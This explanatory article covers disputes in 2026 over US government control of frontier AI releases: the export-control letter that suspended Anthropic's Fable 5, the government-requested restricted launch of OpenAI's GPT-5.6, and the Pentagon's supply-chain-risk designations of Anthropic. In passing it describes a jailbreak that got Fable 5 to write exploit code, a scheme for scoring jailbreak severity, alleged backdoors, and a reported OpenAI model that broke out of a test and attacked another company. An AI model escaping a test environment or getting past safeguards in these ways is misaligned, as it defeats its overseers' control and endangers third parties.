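# Legal independence of AI developers' safety decisions from government direction

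## What it means for a safety decision to be independent of government

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten in the United States. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are two. Within the law, these companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to sell, and federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary testing. In 2026 the government began to intervene in individual cases. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lift certain limits on the use of Claude, and in June a Commerce Department order led the company to switch off its newest models for all users, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent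 it sets* recounts. Both disputes raise the question of whether a law can protect a developer's safety decisions from government direction, and what such a law would have to say. As of November 2026, no American statute expressly grants that protection.

### The decisions and the people who take them

A safety decision is a developer's decision to release, withhold, restrict, modify or withdraw a model because of the harm it might do. Before launch, the developer decides whether to release the model, delay it for more testing, or give only a few customers access first. Anthropic shared Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws, only with selected partners, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The developer also chooses the model's safeguards. Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public, had more safeguards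 than Mythos. The developer also sets usage restrictions, which limit what customers may do, either in the contract or in the model itself. After launch, it can tighten access, safeguards or usage restrictions, or withdraw the model.

Government can take an interest in each of these steps, including the less visible ones. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that joins can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can share the choice of these early customers with officials.

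Inside the companies, executives make most safety decisions and boards oversee them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the main role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments on the basis of risk assessments and checks major contracts against the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when the company justifies going ahead partly by how little danger its model adds to what already exists, approval must also come from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to guard its public mission. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's later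 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

The companies wrote these arrangements and can change them. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary. A statute that protected "the developer's decision" without further conditions would therefore protect whatever process the company had at the time.

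### Law, instruction and pressure

Neither company asks for independence from the law. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's statute on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In its policy, Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged whether each developer's safety case was adequate, and accepts that national regulation may be the way to do this. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that a spokesperson told the news agency AFP the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

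The dispute is over whether an official may tell a developer what to do with a particular model when no general rule requires it. By comparison, a judge must apply the statutes that the legislature passes, and the legislature can change them, but no minister may dictate a verdict. Statutory independence is protection of this kind, in which an act of a legislature shields a defined class of decisions from direction. The comparison is imperfect because a developer, unlike a judge, has a product to sell.

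Government direction can be formal or informal. Formal direction is an order with legal force. It cites a legal power and is usually written, and the company may be able to ask a court to review it. Informal pressure is a request, a threat or a withheld favour that an official uses to change a decision without issuing an order. Informal pressure can lead to a formal order within hours. A senior White House official told Politico that the June order against Anthropic was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

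Much informal contact with officials leaves a developer's independence intact. Officials may argue, warn and plead, and a developer that changes its mind because the warning was sound has still made its own decision. American courts already draw a line for speech, which the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes as one between convincing and coercing. The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. The test is whether the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably convey a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It is a separate question whether releasing a model, or refusing to release one, counts as speech.

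An intervention is ad hoc when the government acts on one company or model without following a standard and procedure that it published beforehand. According to the Atlantic Council, such a standard would need to specify at least four things: which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as a national emergency rather than a fixable bug, how much notice a company gets, and how an order can be appealed or narrowed. A rule-based intervention can be harsher than an ad hoc one, since a statute could ban a whole class of models while an ad hoc intervention could be just a polite request to one firm.

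Legal force does not settle the matter either. The June order had it, yet no public criteria for restricting a deployed model existed when Commerce issued the order. The framework under Order 14409 might have filled the gap, but Order 14409 leaves the threshold for covered models to a classified benchmarking process, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had still not released the framework. Officials may well be following a rule, but outsiders cannot check, so a developer without access to the text is in much the same position as if there were no rule.

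### Two directions of interference

A government can try to stop a release that the developer thinks is safe, or to remove a limit that the developer thinks is necessary. The developer's legal protection differs between these situations, as two hypothetical cases illustrate.

Suppose that a developer called Larch has built a model that writes control software for factories. Its own staff and an outside evaluator judge the risk acceptable. Three days before launch, an official asks Larch to wait, gives no reason, and mentions that his agency is also considering Larch's application for an export licence. To be free to refuse, Larch needs an exclusive channel, which is a rule that only one named body may stop a release, and only by one named procedure. If that procedure requires a written finding of harm and quick review by a court, the official's request has no legal weight and Larch can launch.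 Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. But the agency could still delay the export licence to punish Larch for launching, so Larch also needs a ban on retaliation and some way to prove that a delay was retaliatory.

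Suppose a second developer, Rowan, sells a model to a federal health agency. The model refuses to give detailed help with altering viruses. The agency wants the refusal switched off for its whole staff. Rowan says no, though it would agree to switch it off for a few vetted laboratories. The agency threatens to cancel the contract and to have every other department and their contractors drop Rowan too.

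Rowan needs a law that lets the agency decline to buy its product but not punish it. The agency could end its own contract, but it could not use the disagreement to destroy business unconnected with the disputed use. If officials also ordered Rowan to remove the refusal, Rowan would need a bar on compelled changes to safeguards as well. An exclusive channel for suspending models would not help, because nobody is trying to suspend anything, and Rowan cannot expect a law that forces the agency to keep buying a product it finds unsuitable. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was similar. Raul (2026), who signed a brief on the company's side, writes in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that Anthropic would not allow uses such as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

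A clause written for Larch's situation can therefore fail to protect Rowan. Order 14409 says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. That list does not include usage restrictions.

### Which instruments a president can change alone

Even well-chosen wording protects a developer only as far as the legal instrument containing it allows. American law offers four main kinds of instrument, listed here from hardest to easiest for a president to undo.

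| Instrument | Who can change it | What a president can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress plus three-quarters of the states, by amendment; courts decide what the right covers | Nothing to the text |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or with two-thirds of both houses against a veto | Veto a new statute, but not repeal an existing one |
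| Contract with the government | Both parties together | Have an agency end it where its terms or the law allow |
| Executive order | The president | Sign, amend or revoke it at any time |

An executive order may not outlast the president who signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that President Biden signed Order 14110, the main AI order of his term, in October 2023, and that President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An order can also fail to protect a developer while it is still in force. Order 14409 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models, and the order's disclaimer about licensing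 gave the company no grounds to sue.

A contract gives a developer terms it can enforce, but only against the party that signed, and federal contracts commonly let the government end them for its own convenience. Constitutional rights, by contrast, are very hard to take away, but they are general, and a company may learn how they apply to AI models only after months in court.

That leaves a statute as the natural place for a specific and lasting guarantee. Congress has already delegated broad powers over exports and procurement to the executive, so a new act would have to specify which of those powers it overrides. Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation would also have to survive a veto from an administration that wants a light touch. The Atlantic Council, which favours a statute, concedes that none can stop a future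 administration from acting differently. A statute would still give companies a standard to cite and courts a standard to enforce.

### The case for independence and the case against

The first argument for independence is predictability. A frontier system can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and a developer that doesn't know what might take it off the market cannot plan or promise its customers much. The second argument is that people who have tested a model for months usually know it better than an official who has just learned of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in AI. This argument is weaker where the government does its own testing, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does under agreements with developers, although the Atlantic Council calls that office underfunded.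 The third argument concerns favouritism. Because there are so few rivals, a hold on one company's model benefits the others, and an official who can impose or lift it without publishing reasons can trade it for something else. Homeland Security News Wire objected to the June order because a few actors had made the decision in private, based on reports the public could not read. That objection holds even if nobody intended any favouritism, because outsiders could not check.

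The case against independence is that private companies with products to sell would decide how much risk everyone else must bear. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, treats even Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a warning, because the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives. Drug companies, she notes, must run clinical trials under a public framework, and AI has no equivalent. Anthropic's own policy says the company cannot commit alone to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry, since a developer that paused alone might let rivals with weaker protections set the pace. That may be a sound reason, but it means that competition helps set the level of caution. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries about leaving AI to "capricious political appointees" but still calls the national security risks very real, citing an OpenAI model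 that broke out of a test and attacked another company. Most of these concerns support binding rules and outside testing, which are compatible with independence from case-by-case instruction. Hatheway herself thinks that a review by intelligence officials and industry executives would be no better than the companies' discretion. The harder objection is that a model already in wide use might cause an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The Atlantic Council would keep an emergency power for such cases but require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the order, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless the government brings new evidence.

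## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, the federal government had no public procedure for stopping a model release, and official policy was against creating one. According to Semafor, the administration had begun as laissez-faire on AI and had removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews of frontier models. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and officials began to worry about what attackers could do with such a model. Between June and August, they used an executive order, an export-control letter and a simple request to influence when two companies released their newest models to the public and who got them first.

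### The voluntary review of 2 June

In May, the White House had a draft of the executive order ready and had invited the heads of AI companies to watch President Trump sign it, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials had spent weeks arguing over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing of new models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same as the draft and made testing voluntary.

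Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the review. The text published by the White House required them to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director would then determine which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask for that determination while still building a model. It could then decide whether to offer officials up to 30 days of early access and a say in choosing the trusted partners.

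The order sets no limit on the time between release to the trusted partners and release to everyone else, so it gives developers no guidance on how long a restricted launch should last. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute, although Commerce acted against Anthropic ten days later. The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework, and it disclaims any power to license models. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

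### The export-control letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, well before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

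Three days after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that specified exports now need a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He relied on a 2018 export-control statute, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used in this way. Lawyers doubt that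 the statute covers models that customers reach over the internet.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whose access the letter still allowed, and left its other models running. The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as those abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and any mistake risked the penalties that Lutnick had threatened.

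In his letter, Lutnick demanded licences but did not order Anthropic to withdraw anything, so a statute that only barred officials from ordering a model's withdrawal might not have covered it. A protective statute would also need to cover restrictions on who may use a model, because these can have the same effect as a ban if the developer cannot tell its users apart.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told the company that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. This came from a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells Anthropic's models. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour, and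 that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models such as its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the public had no copy of the Amazon report to check it against. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported the company in an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The law firm Mayer Brown gives the government more credit, finding a factual basis in the public record for Lutnick's worry about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do in an attack. But it considers it unprecedented to use that worry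 to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could launch anything, because every safeguard now in use has such weaknesses. The government had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials might still have disagreed with Anthropic if a standard had existed, but the dispute would at least have been about a stated threshold.

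### What Anthropic promised in return for its models

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. A person close to the company told Reuters that its technical staff met officials virtually every day at first. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return first, for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access to the model.

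Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. His letter cited a new risk evaluation and commitments by Anthropic (Cyber Security News, 2026). The company had agreed to tell the government about any malicious use of Fable or Mythos, to search for security risks and report what it found, and to cooperate with officials on how it releases its present and later models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

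Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give designated officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them during testing. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes. It will also provide computing power for government tests and research, and work towards a voluntary, industry-wide evaluation standard.

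Under Order 14409, a developer can decline to give early access without penalty. Anthropic's promises make its cooperation less voluntary. It has promised to work with the government on releases it has not yet planned, and Commerce can bring back the controls if it decides that the company has broken its promises.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a shutdown. The classifier also did not address the nationality problem. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)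 found it unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

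The suit ended without settling that question. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, which is very little time for litigation, and Legion then had no reason to continue. A right to sue would help a developer in this position only if a court could act within days.

### GPT-5.6 and control by request

While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had been previewing them to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve customers individually.

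Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built its testing framework, a source told Axios. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman also discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. In Axios' account, there was no signed order and nobody cited a legal power.

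OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved the partners, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers first had to be cleared. The request changed OpenAI's plans. Altman wrote that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

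OpenAI's own assessment of the model had not led it to plan such a tight restriction. Sol did not reach the Critical level of cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that no benchmark can capture every way of using a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The company may therefore have wanted some staging anyway, and the public record does not show how much of the delay it would have chosen.

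OpenAI objected politely, saying it did not want government control over access to become "the long-term default" because such control kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend networks. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release and hoped to help design a repeatable process for later models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that a source had told Axios the day before that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July and said it had received a go-ahead from government leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Altman told CNBC that the company had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and had made many changes along the way.

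The request to OpenAI was almost as effective as the letter to Anthropic. The public went without Fable 5 for 18 days under threat of prosecution, and GPT-5.6 reached general users 13 days late at the request of two government offices. For outsiders, however, the legal difference was large. Legion could ask a judge to strike down a signed letter. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 but was not among the 20 would have had no order to challenge, and according to OpenAI's announcement, the decision to exclude it was OpenAI's.

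### Access lists, a secret framework and a new task force

In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was taking over decisions about which organisations got early access to frontier models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of its equivalent, Daybreak. A source said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week, would put the White House in charge of deciding who could use new models.

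Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, but gives it no role in deciding who may use a model. Under the voluntary framework, developers and officials are supposed to choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had gone beyond the text of the order in under seven weeks.

A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases, that companies choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". This fairly describes Order 14409, but it is harder to reconcile with the events of June, since Lutnick had announced that his office worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

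The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained, but it was still secret in mid-October. A developer that takes part presumably knows the terms, but its customers, its competitors and Congress cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence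 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its charter also calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities".

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. Clayton said he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, and that the group would look at what Congress might do. By this description, the Force is an advisory body, but some of its leaders hold powers in their own offices. A report that recommends using existing authorities could also encourage more letters like the one of 12 June.

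Commerce returned to export controls in November, this time with a published rule on remote access to advanced chips, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also removes a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had written that control, and the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce it. Chip exporters could now plan around a detailed rule, but model developers still had no public rule on when Commerce might send a letter. No further directive against a model appears to have followed by early December.

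### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. It concedes that no single step did so, but says the steps together let the president's officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank believes companies cooperate because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models, and the think tank argues that future requests will carry the same implied threat.

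OpenAI's motives are less certain than this suggests. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable shutdown, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Operating without a required licence is also unlawful, whereas nothing made public shows that OpenAI would have broken a law by launching on schedule. But Commerce had just written a licence requirement for one company and put it into force the same day, and an executive deciding whether to refuse a request would have to take that nearly as seriously as a statute. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of June and July. Whether it still fits after August depends on a framework that the public cannot read.

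The think tank's larger worry is that officials could abuse their control over releases. They could secretly give only one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank presents both examples as hypotheticals, and there is no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

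The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes licensing far more but reaches a similar verdict, that the informal White House process is worse in some respects than a formal one. It compares the process with the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Cato opposes an FDA for AI because it expects such an agency to serve the biggest companies and punish politically unpopular ones. But the FDA follows an established process and must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A vetting regime that Congress created would also have to give public reasons and allow appeals. By contrast, nobody outside the negotiations knows what made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to sell, or what later made them safe enough.

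The comparison leaves out speed, an advantage of the informal process. Both restrictions ended in under three weeks, whereas a drug review takes many months. Cato also warns that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case suggests that companies that take part are at risk too. Anthropic had taken part in testing before the launch and, by one account, had received approval, but the government still restricted the model three days later. A developer cannot rely on an informal approval if another department is free to disregard it.

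On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the CNBC story in ChinaTechNews. David Sacks, who had been Trump's first AI czar, commented that the rest of the world would not play by American rules "if we bog ourselves down". With foreign rivals that close, an American developer can lose customers if a release is delayed by even two or three weeks, so it has a reason to accept officials' conditions quickly rather than contest them.

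## The Pentagon dispute and two definitions of supply chain risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began months before the June export-control letter. Officials wanted Anthropic to remove certain limits, and when it refused, the Pentagon invoked two procurement laws that let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The rulings differed largely because one law uses the verb "subvert" to describe the danger and the other uses "manipulate".

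### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. Staff could use the models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked the models to do.

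The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told the company to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

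Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also thought that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Both objections were partly about what the model could safely do, so keeping the bans was a safety decision as well as a moral one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

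Michael complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. Lin noted that this was an offer to allow exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations apart from its usage policy.

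On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin saw these threats as contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

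Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### What the government barred

President Trump responded on Truth Social the next afternoon, before the deadline, by directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll.

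Agencies outside the dispute complied at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

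The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards, with a four-page risk memo from Michael dated 2 March and formal determinations that Hegseth signed on 3 March. Anthropic received two notices on 4 March, one under each statute, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Yet that morning, with the designations already signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defence contracts.

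### Two definitions, word by word

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A Lawfare analysis written soon after the designation found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025, so courts had little precedent.

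| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts that create the risk | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target of those acts | The design, integrity, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The design, integrity or operation of covered information technology products |
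| Harmful result | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | Also includes denying or disrupting how the product works, but has "manipulate" in place of "degrade" |
| Contracts affected | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Potentially any federal contract |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |

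Both lists of acts start with sabotage and the malicious introduction of an unwanted function. The older law's list ends with "otherwise subvert", and the 2018 law's ends with "otherwise manipulate". To subvert something is to undermine it, usually from within. "Manipulate" can be hostile, as when a trader manipulates a market, or neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls. The 2018 law also replaced "adversary" with "any person", which includes the supplier itself. The courts had to decide whether either list covers a company that openly tells its customer what a product may not do and builds the product accordingly.

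### Why the California designation failed

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The company had enforced its usage restrictions in good faith, and she reasoned, according to the National Law Review, that this was not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions supported her reading, describing the risk as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

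The government therefore needed evidence that Anthropic might undermine the Pentagon's systems. Michael had written in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and had warned of hidden backdoors. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic, and Michael had linked much of that distrust to the company's statements in the press.

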